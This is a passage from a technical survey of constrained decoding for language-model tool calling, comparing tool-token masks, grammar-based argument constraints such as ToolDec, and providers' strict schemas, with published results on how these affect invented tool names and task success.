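For a small pool of tools, a simpler solution is to have the model score every full name and then compare the results, which gives the true shares directly. This takes little computation with 20 tools, but far too much for each call with 47,000. Giving each tool a single token allows the same kind of exact comparison in one step, whatever the size of the pool.

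### Why longer names can win

Beam search introduces another bias when names differ in length. It usually averages the log-probabilities of a name's tokens, because multiplying the probabilities would put long names at a disadvantage. In Wang and colleagues' earlier example of two music tools, one name ends at its fourth token, "usa", which has a probability of 0.7. The other continues after "spain", which has a probability of 0.3. If all the other tokens have a probability of 1, averaging lets the less likely tool win once its name has 14 tokens.

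The logarithm of 1 is 0, so only the fourth token affects the sum of the logarithms. The other tokens still count towards the length by which the search divides that sum. The tool with "usa" scores $\ln 0.7 / 4$, or about −0.089. If the other name has $n$ tokens, it scores $\ln 0.3 / n$, and it ranks first when

$$\frac{\ln 0.3}{n} > \frac{\ln 0.7}{4}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n > 4 \times \frac{\ln 0.3}{\ln 0.7} \approx 13.5$$

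Every token beyond the 14th improves the less likely tool's score further.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Matters*, found the same problem in systems that recommend products by writing out their titles. They call the near-certain tokens "ghost tokens", because they add to a title's length without changing its probability. They rank titles by total log-probability instead of the average. In the music example, this would always favour the tool with "usa". Bao and colleagues report more accurate recommendations, but their method also adds scores from a second model, so the gain isn't due to the ranking rule alone. Average scores remain in use, for example in *FlashTrie* (2026), which speeds up beam search with a trie.

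Single tokens avoid this bias. When Wang and colleagues compared how often different kinds of identifier led to invented tools, they left out constrained beam search to keep the bias from affecting the results for longer names. All the results in that comparison therefore come from models without a mask.

### The guarantee and its conditions

If the mask permits only tools in the pool whenever the model names a tool, the nonexistent-tool rate is zero. This follows from the masked softmax and doesn't depend on the model's quality, the wording of the request or the sampling method. A trie gives the same guarantee for names made of several tokens, provided the model finishes the name. With single tokens, the mask also leaves the model's relative preferences among tools unchanged.

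The guarantee holds only if the program applies the mask at the right time. In ToolGen, if a fault left the mask off during an action turn, the model could generate ordinary words again. The program must also ignore tool tokens generated without the mask. Otherwise, it could run a real tool that the model had only mentioned in a thought.

The list of permitted tools must also be up to date. When a developer withdraws a tool, removing its token's ID from the list makes the token impossible to generate, with no retraining. A new tool's token must be trained as well as added to the list.

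At least one token has to be allowed. If a user has no permitted tools, the mask sets every logit to minus infinity and the softmax formula divides zero by zero. In that case, the program has to skip the tool step or allow a token that means no tool call.

Finally, the developer needs access to the logits, or to a service that applies the mask. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* reported that services such as OpenAI's did not provide the full probabilities, so their users could not apply a mask. Xu and Bouyarmane note that the major providers now offer constrained output. However, these services limit how many values a list may contain. Documentation from 2024 gives OpenAI's limit as 1,000, and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. Dedicated tool tokens require even more access, because the developer has to add rows to the model's matrices and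 train them. This usually means using a model with open weights.

### Narrowing the mask to one request

The program can restrict the permitted set $A$ to the tools available for a given request. For example, a company might let some employees read invoices but not pay them, or a user might have connected a calendar but no email account. A mask that permits all 46,985 tools in ToolGen's dataset ensures that the chosen tool exists, but the user may not have access to it. Leaving unavailable tools out of $A$ prevents the model from choosing them.

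If the user in the Oslo example has no access to get_weather, the mask allows only get_past_weather and convert_currency. Their logits are 1 and 0, so their probabilities become 73% and 27%. The ratio between them is the same as before, so narrowing the mask is as exact as the original masking. But neither tool can answer the question, and the new percentages don't show that the best tool is missing.

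Recommendation systems already use masks in this way. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) restricts a model to items a business currently wants to show, for example by excluding those that are too old. Each item's code has several tokens, so the permitted codes form a trie. The paper reports that simple ways of searching a trie are too slow on the specialised chips that run large models, and develops a faster one.

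The time needed to prepare the mask matters more when the permitted set changes with every request, because the program can't reuse an earlier mask. Xu and Bouyarmane found that XGrammar, a widely used program for constrained output, took 2.7 seconds to prepare a list of 100,000 text values, while their own trie took 67 milliseconds. Single tool tokens don't need a trie, so the program only has to look up the IDs of the permitted tokens.

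Narrowing also distorts the choice among longer identifiers, even when the model is perfect. Suppose a model gives 100 tools equal probability, and 50 of them share one first code while the other 50 share another. If the user may use 40 tools from the first group and ten from the second, each permitted tool should have a probability of 2%. Under stepwise masking, however, each first code still gets 50%, because the model's probabilities don't account for how many tools the mask will remove later. The 40 permitted tools in the first group then get 1.25% each, and the ten in the second get 5% each.

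Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, prove that in document search this kind of error cannot fall below a certain level when the available documents are a random subset of all possible ones. That level is higher when relevance is concentrated on fewer documents. Training the model on exactly the subset it searches would remove the error, but this is impractical when each user has a different set of tools.

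A program can also narrow the choice of tools as a plan develops. GNN4Plan, which Gao and colleagues compare with GRAFT, limits each step to tools that can follow the previous one in the map of tool connections. Every step in its plans therefore followed the map, on all four datasets and with all three language models. But its plans were correct much less often, as these results with Llama-3.2-3B show.

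| Dataset | GNN4Plan: allowed steps | GNN4Plan: exact plans | GRAFT: allowed steps | GRAFT: exact plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 100% | 18.4% | 99% | 62.4% |
| Multimedia | 100% | 37.7% | 99% | 74.8% |
| UltraTool | 100% | 16.8% | 95% | 65.2% |
| ToolBench | 100% | 6.6% | 36% | 41.8% |

The table doesn't show that this restriction makes plans worse, because the systems also differ in other ways. For example, GNN4Plan uses a separate network to match subtasks to tools. GRAFT learns the map during training but can still generate forbidden steps when it writes a plan. Using the map to mask GRAFT's tokens would rule out those steps, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

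## Arguments, and the alternative of constraining ordinary text

A tool token identifies only the tool, so the arguments can still be malformed. Another mask can restrict them to the tool's specified format. The same kind of mask can also restrict tool names written as ordinary text, so a developer can rule out nonexistent tools without adding tokens.

### How models write arguments after a tool token

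ToolkenGPT's separate prompt for arguments contains only examples of the chosen tool. For the maths tests, Hao and colleagues picked four such examples at random from the training data. The ReAct prompt in their comparison contained only five tool calls in all, but the questions involved 13 functions, so at least eight functions had no example.

In the household simulator VirtualHome, ToolkenGPT needs no written arguments. To sit on a chair, for example, the model generates an action token and then an object token, chosen from 25 actions and 32 objects. All of ToolkenGPT's plans used only actions and objects that exist, compared with 74% of plans from ordinary prompting, but 18% of ToolkenGPT's plans broke some other rule of the simulator and could not run.

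ToolGen gives the model the chosen tool's documentation instead of examples. Its mask covers only the tool's name, so the model can still generate arguments that don't match the documentation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Syntax Error-Free and Generalizable Tool Use for LLMs via Finite-State Decoding*, measured how often arguments go wrong in ToolkenGPT. On multi-step maths problems, 27.9% of the model's attempts included at least one faulty call, even though the tool tokens ruled out invented tool names. In one problem, the model passed the word "pi" to a multiplication function that accepts only numbers. In another, it ended the argument list with a full stop instead of the required equals sign, so the program did not detect the end of the call.

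### ToolDec's finite-state machine

Zhang and colleagues prevent such errors with ToolDec, which masks tokens throughout the call. It relies on a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. They define it by five components:

$$(S, V, g, s_0, R)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $V$ is the model's vocabulary, $s_0$ is the starting state and $R$ marks where generation ends. The function $g(s, a)$ gives the next state when the model generates token $a$ in state $s$. If $g(s, a)$ has no value, token $a$ is forbidden in state $s$. The program masks the forbidden tokens, lets the model pick one of the others, and then moves to the next state.

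The program builds the machine from each tool's documentation. In the starting state, the model may write anything, including a special marker that opens a tool call. The marker leads to a trie of the tools' text names, like the one for get_weather and get_past_weather. The end of each name leads to a chain of smaller machines, one for each of that tool's argument values. A machine for whole numbers, for instance, accepts a sign and digits but no letters.

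In one of their examples, the model has four tools (add, exp, square and sqrt) and has to find the area of a square with a side of 5.

| Text so far | Permitted next | The model picks |
|---|---|---|
| Its area | any token | "is" |
| Its area is | any token | the marker that opens a call |
| Its area is (call opened) | "add", "exp", "sq" | "sq" |
| Its area is sq | "uare", "rt" | "uare" |
| Its area is square | "(" | "(" |
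| Its area is square( | "+", "-", "1" to "9" | "5" |
| Its area is square(5 | "0" to "9", ")" | ")" |
| Its area is square(5) | any token | |

At the third step, the model might have ranked "product" or "power" highest, but neither begins a real name in this pool. At the sixth, it cannot write "five" or a plain 0, because this small machine requires a first digit from 1 to 9. A grammar that is too strict can therefore block a correct call, so a developer has to check the grammar as carefully as any other code.

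Optional parameters require a branch in the machine. Suppose get_weather requires a city and a date and also accepts a temperature unit. The machine blocks the closing bracket until the model has written both required values, then allows either the bracket or a comma followed by "unit". The machine can also require a date to have the form 2026-12-11, but if the user asked about Friday, December 11, it would still accept 2026-12-12, which is a Saturday.

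ToolDec assumes that no two tools share a name, because a completed name must identify a single program. Zhang and colleagues suggest renaming tools that share a name, which can also make obscure names clearer to the model.

### What the constraint added

The main test used ToolLLM, a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned in 2023 to call real web services from descriptions in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues chose two of the hardest groups of tasks, one needing about seven tools per task and the other about eight. The model passes a task if it reaches an answer within five steps. The win rate is the share of tasks in which another language model prefers its answer over ChatGPT's, and the error rate is the share of tasks with at least one faulty call.

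| System | I2: pass | I2: win | I2: errors | I3: pass | I3: win | I3: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39% | – | 8% | 29% | – | 7% |
| ToolLLM | 32% | 44% | 39% | 18% | 44% | 47% |
| ToolLLM with name repair | 38% | 48% | 19% | 23% | 49% | 23% |
| ToolLLM with ToolDec | 42% | 55% | 0% | 34% | 60% | 0% |

Even after fine-tuning, ToolLLM's most common error was inventing names. When asked for Chuck Norris jokes, it left "search_" off the start of a real tool's name. In another task, it passed a video ID to a QR code generator that has no such parameter. When its output was constrained, the model wrote the full tool name in the first case and sent no arguments in the second.

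Name repair replaces an unknown tool name with a real one that has a similar ending. This halved the errors but raised the win rate by only 4 or 5 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the repair often picking the wrong tool. ToolDec instead constrains the model as it writes, so the model's own probabilities determine which real name it completes. The pass rate rose partly because a model has more of its five steps left when it wastes none on failed calls, so the higher win rate is better evidence that the answers improved.

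A later version of the paper includes Mistral-Instruct, a general-purpose model not trained specifically on these tools. Without ToolDec's constraint, its syntax error rate was above 90%, compared with more than 20% for the fine-tuned ToolLLM. ToolDec reduced both rates to zero. Training therefore got ToolLLM to follow the format most of the time, while the constraint eliminated syntax errors even in a model that rarely followed the format without it.

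ToolkenGPT already prevents invalid tool names, so ToolDec constrained only the arguments when the two were combined. It required valid numbers, commas between them and the right number of arguments for each function.

| System | Correct | Time per problem | Faulty calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolkenGPT | 10.3% | 7.76 s | 27.9% |
| ToolkenGPT with retries | 14.7% | 10.39 s | 0% |
| ToolkenGPT with ToolDec | 13.2% | 5.95 s | 0% |

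With retries, the model goes back after a failed call and tries its next most probable token. Zhang and colleagues report 68 problems, so the three systems solved seven, ten and nine of them. Those counts are too small to rank the systems by accuracy, but ToolDec took 43% less time than the retries. Removing every malformed call led to only two more correct solutions, which suggests that most of the failures had other causes.

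### Choosing a tool by its text name

Constraining text names with a grammar therefore prevents calls to nonexistent tools as reliably as masking tool tokens does. It adds no rows to the model's matrices and, in the ToolLLM version, requires no training. Adding a tool requires only a new branch in the trie and a state machine for the tool's arguments.

Zhang and colleagues tested this advantage by training ToolkenGPT on four of the 13 maths functions. For comparison, they trained a single token that opens a call to any tool, after which the model wrote the tool's name as text under the trie. On multi-step problems involving the other nine functions, the single-token version was about eight times as accurate as ToolkenGPT. Its accuracy on questions about Wikidata also held up when 204 of the 234 relations were new. ToolkenGPT had no trained tokens for the new tools, so the comparison shows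 how much easier it is to add tools by text name, but not that text names work better once both methods have been trained on a tool.

Another test used 55 functions of a film database. A model with full documentation in its prompt produced the correct sequence of calls for 15% of requests. With ToolDec and no documentation, it did so for 23%, and the prompt shrank from 1,974 tokens to 880. Part of the gain may come from the function names, because the researchers rewrote the functions to fit ToolDec's format.

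Selecting a tool by name alone works only when names are informative. A model can guess what number_of_children returns, but P1346, Wikidata's identifier for the winner of a competition, gives no clue to its meaning. A grammar would ensure only that the model wrote a valid identifier, not that it chose the right one. With tool tokens, the model can learn each tool's purpose from examples, whatever the tool is called. It also writes the name in one step, which avoids the distortion that stepwise masking causes in longer names.

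### Strict schemas at OpenAI and Anthropic

The large providers now offer the text-based version as a setting. The developer describes each tool's arguments in a schema, a machine-readable list of parameters and their types, and marks the tool as strict. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the service turns the schemas into grammars and uses them to mask the model's output, which guarantees that the arguments match the schema and that the tool's name is valid. If a booking tool needs a whole number of passengers, the call contains 2 and not "two". OpenAI likewise states that its strict setting makes a function's arguments follow the schema.

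A strict schema doesn't control whether the model calls a tool. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, developers can guarantee both a call and its format by combining the strict setting with one that forces the model to use one of its tools. This is useful when a program always needs a call, but the model can no longer choose not to make one.

The guarantees have conditions. In OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, every parameter must be required, so a developer who wants an optional one has to let it take an empty value. A schema can have at most 5,000 properties and ten levels of nesting. The output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches its length limit partway through. OpenAI also warns that a model may invent values when the user's input is unrelated to the schema, because it tries to fill in the format anyway.

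Anthropic also supports only part of the schema language, and its ready-made tools for controlling a computer or browser don't accept the strict setting. It stores compiled schemas for up to 24 hours, separately from the conversation and with weaker protection. Developers therefore must not put patients' data in parameter names or lists of allowed values.

OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reports that a new GPT-4o model scored 100% on a test of complex schemas, while a GPT-4 model from the previous year scored less than 40%. The comparison overstates the effect of the constraint, since OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand such schemas.

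### Structural tags in open software

Developers who run open models themselves can use programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which support structural tags. The developer specifies the marker that opens a tool call, the schema that applies after it and the marker that closes it. The model writes freely until it produces the opening marker, follows the schema until the closing marker, then writes freely again. Structural tags generalize ToolDec's switch between text and tool calls.

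Without such a switch, a schema can stop tool calls altogether. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, describes an experiment by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a schema for the final answer applied from the first token. Every open model they tested went from always calling a tool to never calling one. In Qwen models, a tool call begins with an angle bracket, which the schema forbade at every step. Further training didn't help, because it can't raise the probability of a masked token.

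### Effects on the quality of answers

Output can be in a valid format and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into a schema. All of them produced valid output more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. For three models, the researchers also had the provider enforce the schema on 115 examples. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. The share of valid outputs rose for two Gemini models but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4, so enforcement by the provider doesn't always produce valid output.

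Enforcement can also make answers worse, though estimates of the loss vary. *The Format Tax* (2026), as Lee summarises it, found that asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and that enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes more of the harm to enforcement. In its tests, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. Enforcement did not change which function the models selected. The loss seems to depend so much on the model that a developer would have to measure it for the model in use.

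One explanation, from *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, is that constraints help when they remove syntax errors without disturbing the model's search for an answer, but do harm when they turn a visibly broken output into a valid but wrong one that no later check will catch. In that study, accuracy improved when the schema had a field for the model's reasoning or when the constraint started later. One model's results also differed between vLLM and SGLang, so the software can matter as well as the grammar.

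Constraining tool names can produce large gains. When Lee and colleagues limited Qwen2.5-7B to valid names and a valid format, its score for choosing the right tool rose from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. The same constraint lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 83.6% to 60.9% on another benchmark, which tests whether a model recognises that no tool fits. Lee and colleagues reduced this harm by combining the constraint with their more familiar tool names.

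Lee, who is not one of those researchers, examined the trade-off more closely by giving each of three Qwen3 models 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle and 200 that none could. The grammar allowed the ten tool names and the word "None", so the models could always decline. The table shows the percentage of correct responses to the English requests.

| Model size | No tool fits: free text | No tool fits: grammar | A tool fits: free text | A tool fits: grammar |
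|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| 4 billion | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

All three models chose the right tool more often under the grammar, but they also called a tool more often when they should have declined. The grammar both restricts the tool names and ends the answer after one line, so Lee also tested the models with only the one-line limit. For the largest model, this limit alone accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained on requests that a tool could handle. The scoring counts an answer as wrong if it mentions several tools, so the model had probably lost points for long explanations, not for bad choices.

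The grammar sometimes turned a failure to decline into a correct "None". In 545 of these 698 cases, the output without the grammar had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the grammar repairs output without improving the model's judgment. In Korean, the harm was about as large for the middle model but close to zero for the other two. The experiment covers only small models, and a larger one may decide more reliably when to call a tool and when to decline.

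### Checking names afterwards

A developer can also let the model generate text freely and reject invalid tool names before they reach a tool. *ToolRLA* combines this approach with error messages and training examples of recovery, in a system that serves more than 80 investment advisers with 20 tools and a 14-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning also discourages invented names in the first place. The model tries each task eight times, and part of its reward is a product:

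$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{arguments}}$$

$S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the model invents any tool name and 1 otherwise. $S_{\text{coverage}}$ is the share of the necessary tools that the model called, and $S_{\text{arguments}}$ measures how accurate the arguments were. A model that calls two of three necessary tools with perfect arguments gets 1 × 2/3 × 1, or about 0.67. If it also calls an invented tool, it gets 0. When the researcher added the three scores instead of multiplying them, good arguments could offset an invented name, and the overall rate of tool-call errors was 22% rather than 15%.

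This reward probably accounts for much of the fall in invented calls from about 8% to under 1%. The 8% seems to describe the model at the start of reinforcement learning, when its prompt already listed the valid names and it had trained on the recovery examples. At 1,200 requests a day and 2.8 rounds of calls each, a 1% rate would still mean about 34 invented calls a day. The firm runs the model on its own machines, so it could have used a grammar to prevent them entirely.

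In 200 failed tasks, wrong parameter values accounted for 39% of the remaining failures and invented names for 9%. Many of the wrong values were badly formatted IDs or misread dates. A strict schema could prevent the formatting errors, but not a well-formed date for the wrong day.

These methods can work together. ToolDec's test with ToolkenGPT used tool tokens for names and a grammar for arguments, and a program can check calls afterwards whichever method produced them. The table compares each method on its own.

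| | Tool tokens with a mask | Text with a grammar | Text with checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee on names | Only permitted tools can be named | Only names in the grammar can be completed | The model can invent a name, but no tool runs |
| Guarantee on arguments | None without a separate grammar | Correct format, but not correct values | Bad formats caught after the model writes them |
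| Training needed | At least the new tokens' vectors, often the whole model | None | None, though training reduces errors and helps recovery |
| New tools | A new token, usually with further training | A new name and schema | A new entry in the list of tools |
| Prompt length | Short, since the model has learned the tools | Usually includes descriptions, but informative names can suffice | Includes descriptions, plus an error message after each failure |
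| Use with closed models | Rarely possible, since it requires changing the model | Possible where the provider offers strict schemas | Possible with any model |

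## Measured effects on invented tool names

A mask that permits only real tools prevents calls to nonexistent ones, regardless of what the model has learned. Finding no such calls under a mask therefore mainly confirms that the software works. Experiments can still show how often a model fails to name a real tool without the mask, whether tool tokens alone reduce these failures, and whether preventing them helps the model finish its tasks.

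Measuring the effects of tool tokens and masking separately requires four versions of one model with the same training: text names and tool tokens, each with and without a mask. Comparing the two unmasked versions shows the effect of the tokens, and adding a mask to either one shows the effect of the mask. Most published results instead compare unmasked text names with masked tool tokens, which changes both factors and often the training as well.

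### Household plans in VirtualHome

Hao and colleagues tested ToolkenGPT's household plans in the simulator VirtualHome. They used 297 tasks from an existing collection, 247 for training and 50 for testing. Each task has a goal such as "Read book", a short description of how a person would do it, a starting room and a list of the available objects, such as a television and a novel. The model writes steps like "find novel". A plan that says "find book" would fail if the simulator has no object with that name.

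All the methods used LLaMA-13B. In ordinary prompting, the model read the list of permitted actions and three worked examples, then wrote its plan as text. Two other methods started from the same prompt. Translation replaces each name the model has written with the permitted name closest in meaning, so "tv" becomes "television". Grounded decoding combines the model's logits with scores that favour valid actions and objects as the model writes. ToolkenGPT writes its plans entirely in tool tokens, which in effect masks out all other tokens.

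| Method | Only real names | Plan can run | Correct final state | Correct state at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74% | 42% | 20% | 30% |
| Prompting with translation | 100% | 52% | 24% | 32% |
| Prompting with grounded decoding | 100% | 66% | 38% | 42% |
| ToolkenGPT | 100% | 82% | 68% | 70% |

The first column counts plans, not names, so invented names were less common than the 74% might suggest. If a typical plan had ten names, an error rate of 3% per name would put at least one invented name in about a quarter of the plans.

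Translation fixed the names in 13 of the 50 plans, but only five more plans could run and only two more succeeded. Most of the plans with invented names evidently had other faults. Grounded decoding succeeded on seven more tasks than translation. This may be because an early correction can influence the rest of the plan, but the difference could also be due to chance.

ToolkenGPT succeeded on 34 tasks and grounded decoding on 19. Neither method produced any invalid names, so ToolkenGPT must have chosen better among real actions and objects. Neither correction could catch the earlier mistake of sitting on the desk, for example, because "sit" and "desk" are both valid names.

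The gap shows that learning adds something beyond restriction alone, but not that the learning has to happen in tool tokens. ToolkenGPT was trained on 247 tasks, while the other methods were given three examples. A fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on the same 247 tasks that still writes text but can use only valid names. Hao and colleagues didn't test such a model in VirtualHome. They did compare tool tokens with ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems, where fine-tuning scored slightly higher.

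Li, Liu and colleagues later tested a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and found that the advantage over prompting held.

### ToolGen with and without its mask

Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the token from that of the mask. They gave each model a request in the format it was trained on and counted how many of the tools it named were missing from the dataset of about 47,000. ToolGen received only the request. ToolLlama and GPT-3.5 also received five suitable tools that ChatGPT had selected when the benchmark was built. The researchers also tested ToolLlama without those five tools.

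| Model | Tools in the prompt | Mask | Nonexistent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGen with tool tokens | none | yes | 0% |
| ToolGen with tool tokens | none | no | 7% |
| ToolGen with readable names | none | no | more than 7% |
| ToolLlama | none | no | over 50% |
| ToolLlama and GPT-3.5 | five | no | above 0% |

The first two rows show the effect of the mask, since both use the same trained model. The effect of single tokens can be seen in the second and third rows, where both versions generate tool names from memory, without a list or a mask, but represent those names differently. Single tokens made failures rarer, and the mask eliminated the remaining failures.

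ToolLlama's figure of over 50% is weak evidence about either model because their training differed. ToolLlama learned to choose from a list in its prompt, so without the list it had to recall names it had never needed to memorise, whereas ToolGen had trained on the documentation of every tool. The version of ToolGen with readable names is a much better comparison, because it also had to learn the names.

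The 7% consists of cases where ToolGen generated what Wang and colleagues call "non-tool tokens", such as an ordinary word, when it should have named a tool. This is consistent with the same paper's remark that a single-token tool "does not hallucinate to nonexistent tools". The model can't misspell a single token, so whenever it generates a tool token, it names a tool from the dataset.

Such an output is closer to a missing name than to an invented one like get_forecast, although the program has no tool to run in either case. The unmasked rate for tool tokens is therefore 0% if only tool tokens count as names, and 7% if whatever the model writes in an action turn counts. The second way of counting is fairer in a comparison with text names because it includes every failed attempt to name a tool.

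The table doesn't include readable names with a mask. That combination would also have a nonexistent-tool rate of 0%, but its success on whole tasks would have been informative. Wang and colleagues left it out because constrained beam search favours long names. That reason doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which never compares names of different lengths. A developer might well use greedy decoding with such a system, despite the distortion that stepwise masking causes.

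### Whether fewer invalid names mean more completed tasks

If each tool choice has a 7% chance of failing, independently of the others, a task that needs three tools has about a 20% chance of at least one failure. The mask might therefore noticeably raise the share of completed tasks.

Wang and colleagues compared their four kinds of identifier on whole tasks without a mask. Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer judge. The table shows the percentage of solvable tasks completed in each comparison.

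| Identifier | Original: I1 | I2 | I3 | All | Repeat: I1 | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 58.08 | 56.13 | 44.81 | 55.00 | 52.97 | 45.13 | 36.34 |
| Readable name | 58.79 | 45.28 | 44.81 | 51.87 | 50.20 | 28.91 | 16.39 |
| Cluster path | 50.20 | 45.60 | 32.79 | 45.50 | 39.16 | 20.28 | 17.49 |
| Digits | 34.76 | 29.87 | 46.99 | 35.45 | 21.98 | 9.12 | 11.20 |

In the original test, single tokens beat readable names by about three points overall. The published percentages are consistent with 163 tasks in I1, 106 in I2 and 61 in I3, so the lead amounts to about ten tasks out of 330. The lead comes entirely from I2, as readable names were one task ahead on I1 and the two tied on I3. A judge preferred the single-token model's answers to GPT-3.5's in 47.6% of cases, and the readable-name model's in 47.9%.

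Wang and colleagues attribute the higher completion rate of single tokens to fewer invented tools. That is plausible, but they don't report the rate of invented tools for each group of tasks, so readers can't check whether the I2 gap coincides with more invented names. Digits also have the best score on I3 and by far the worst on I1 and I2, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

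In the repeat, single tokens again scored higher than readable names, but the gap was much larger, at about 16 points on I2 and 20 on I3. Single tokens also led on requests that needed unseen tools, by 45.4% to 33.0%. However, the single-token scores appear to come from the published ToolGen model, which was trained in three stages. Fang and colleagues trained the other versions in two, leaving out the stage in which ToolGen learns from documentation. They also don't say whether they applied a mask to the readable names. If they used the same constrained beam search as for ToolWeaver, the bias towards long names could have lowered the scores for readable names.

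In retrieval, by contrast, the version that Fang and colleagues trained with readable names scored higher than single tokens in six of nine comparisons, as in the original study. Names that help a model recognise the right tool thus seem to work less well when the model must also write them correctly several times in a row within a longer task.

In the original paper, Wang and colleagues report their main results for ToolGen with the mask and their identifier test for ToolGen without it. They don't compare the two, but the comparison is informative about the mask.

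| ToolGen with single tokens | I1 | I2 | I3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results, with mask | 56.13 | 52.20 | 47.54 | 53.28 |
| Identifier test, without mask | 58.08 | 56.13 | 44.81 | 55.00 |

The unmasked model completed about six more of the 330 tasks, but this doesn't mean that the mask did harm. In a third set of results, from the study of ToolGen's training stages, what appears to be the same masked model completed only 51.8% of tasks. Scores therefore vary by a few points between runs, and any benefit of the mask was too small to stand out from that variation.

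Failed choices may do little harm because ToolGen can try again, and a wasted turn matters only if ToolGen reaches its turn limit. The researchers also had every model regenerate its output when it tried to give up or apologised. A mask would help more in a system that ends the task at the first invalid name or charges for every turn.

Removing the mask also barely changed ToolGen's retrieval scores. ToolGen had been trained only to answer with tool tokens when Wang and colleagues measured the scores, so ordinary words had little chance of ranking near the top. Later training on whole tasks taught it to write thoughts and tool arguments too, which probably explains why it sometimes wrote words in place of a tool token.

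### GRAFT's rate of zero

Gao and colleagues measured the nonexistent-tool rate on the Multimedia dataset. It has 40 tools for jobs such as extracting sound from a video or colouring an image, and 500 test requests. All the methods used Llama-3.2-3B. GRAFT had a rate of 0.00%, while five methods that write tool names as text all named some nonexistent tools:

- Direct prompting gives the model the request and the list of tools, and asks for a plan. It had the highest rate.
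- HuggingGPT has the model split the request into subtasks first, then assign a tool to each.
- PLaG adds the map of which tools can follow which, written out as text.
- BeamSearch looks for a path through this map and uses the model to score the options. Its rate was lower than that of direct prompting, but not zero, because some of the candidate tools come from the model itself.
- GTool turns the map into a vector with a separate neural network and gives this to the model along with the request and the list.

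These results show that listing 40 tools in the prompt doesn't stop a small model from inventing others. GRAFT can output only tool tokens, so it would have scored 0.00% before any training, and its score doesn't measure how much the tokens or the training contributed. Gao and colleagues credit the result partly to training on subtasks and whole plans, but this training could affect only which real tools the model picks.

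GRAFT's plans contained more than 1,500 tool names, but the size of the test doesn't strengthen the result. If the model had been free to write anything and had made no mistakes in 1,500 choices, its true failure rate would probably be below 0.2%. Because the model's output was restricted, a test with one name would have been just as conclusive.

The methods also differ in training. The first four used the model without fine-tuning it for the task, while GRAFT was trained in several stages on 1,835 requests from the same dataset. GTool is the closest comparison because it was also fine-tuned, and its invented names suggest that training alone isn't enough. But GTool wrote text without a mask, so comparing it with GRAFT can't separate the effect of the token from that of the mask. Limiting the output to the 40 names with a trie would have given the other five methods a rate of zero too.

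GRAFT's ablations remove parts of the training but keep the restriction on the model's vocabulary. They therefore don't show how often the trained model would write something other than a tool if it could use its full vocabulary.

### Switching the mask on and off in newer models

Hathidara and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of this kind. They rebuilt ToolGen's approach with Gemma3 and Qwen3.5 models and 46,980 ToolBench tools, then ran each trained model with and without the mask. They also trained versions that split each identifier into two new tokens, one for the service (such as TikTok) and one for the function (such as "get trending videos"). The training was otherwise the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of using one token instead of two.

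The test has 500 short requests such as "Show me pre-game odds for today's matches". The model lists its 50 most likely outputs, and the score measures how well these cover the right tools. Hathidara and colleagues report the score with the mask and the ratio between the masked and unmasked scores. The approximate unmasked scores in the table are calculated from these.

| Model | Identifier | With mask | Without mask |
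|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | one token | 43.2% | 32% |
| Gemma3-4B | two tokens | 27.1% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | one token | 55.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | two tokens | 39.2% | 11% |

Without the mask, the models with two-token identifiers lost between two thirds and three quarters of their score. With one token per tool, Gemma lost a quarter and Qwen almost nothing.

A test with the mask therefore understates the advantage of single tokens. The difference is clearest on ToolBench's own I1 requests, which are longer and more detailed. With the mask, Gemma3-4B scored 94.5% with one-token identifiers and 90.8% with two-token identifiers. Without it, the scores fell to about 66% and 38%.

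The two-token models did worse even with the mask on, so invalid outputs don't explain all of the difference. These models had evidently learned less about which tool suits which request. The test counts missed tools, not invented ones, so it measures the effect of invalid outputs only indirectly, through the places they take in the list. It doesn't include readable names, which are usually longer than two tokens but use words the model already knows.

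The results for I1 seem to conflict with ToolGen's, where removing the mask changed almost nothing. Even the version closest to ToolGen's original set-up lost a quarter of its score without the mask. The length of the list probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues scored the first five candidates, while Hathidara and colleagues scored the first 50, and ordinary text can fill many of the lower places without displacing the model's first choice. If so, the mask matters most for systems that need a long list of candidates. The two studies also used different models.

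Size alone doesn't make a model less dependent on the mask. With the same training and one token per tool, Gemma3-12B without the mask kept 66% of its masked score on I1 requests and 84% on the short ones. Gemma3-4B kept 70% and 75%, and Qwen3.5-4B kept 90% and 98%. Model family seems to matter more than size, at least among these three.

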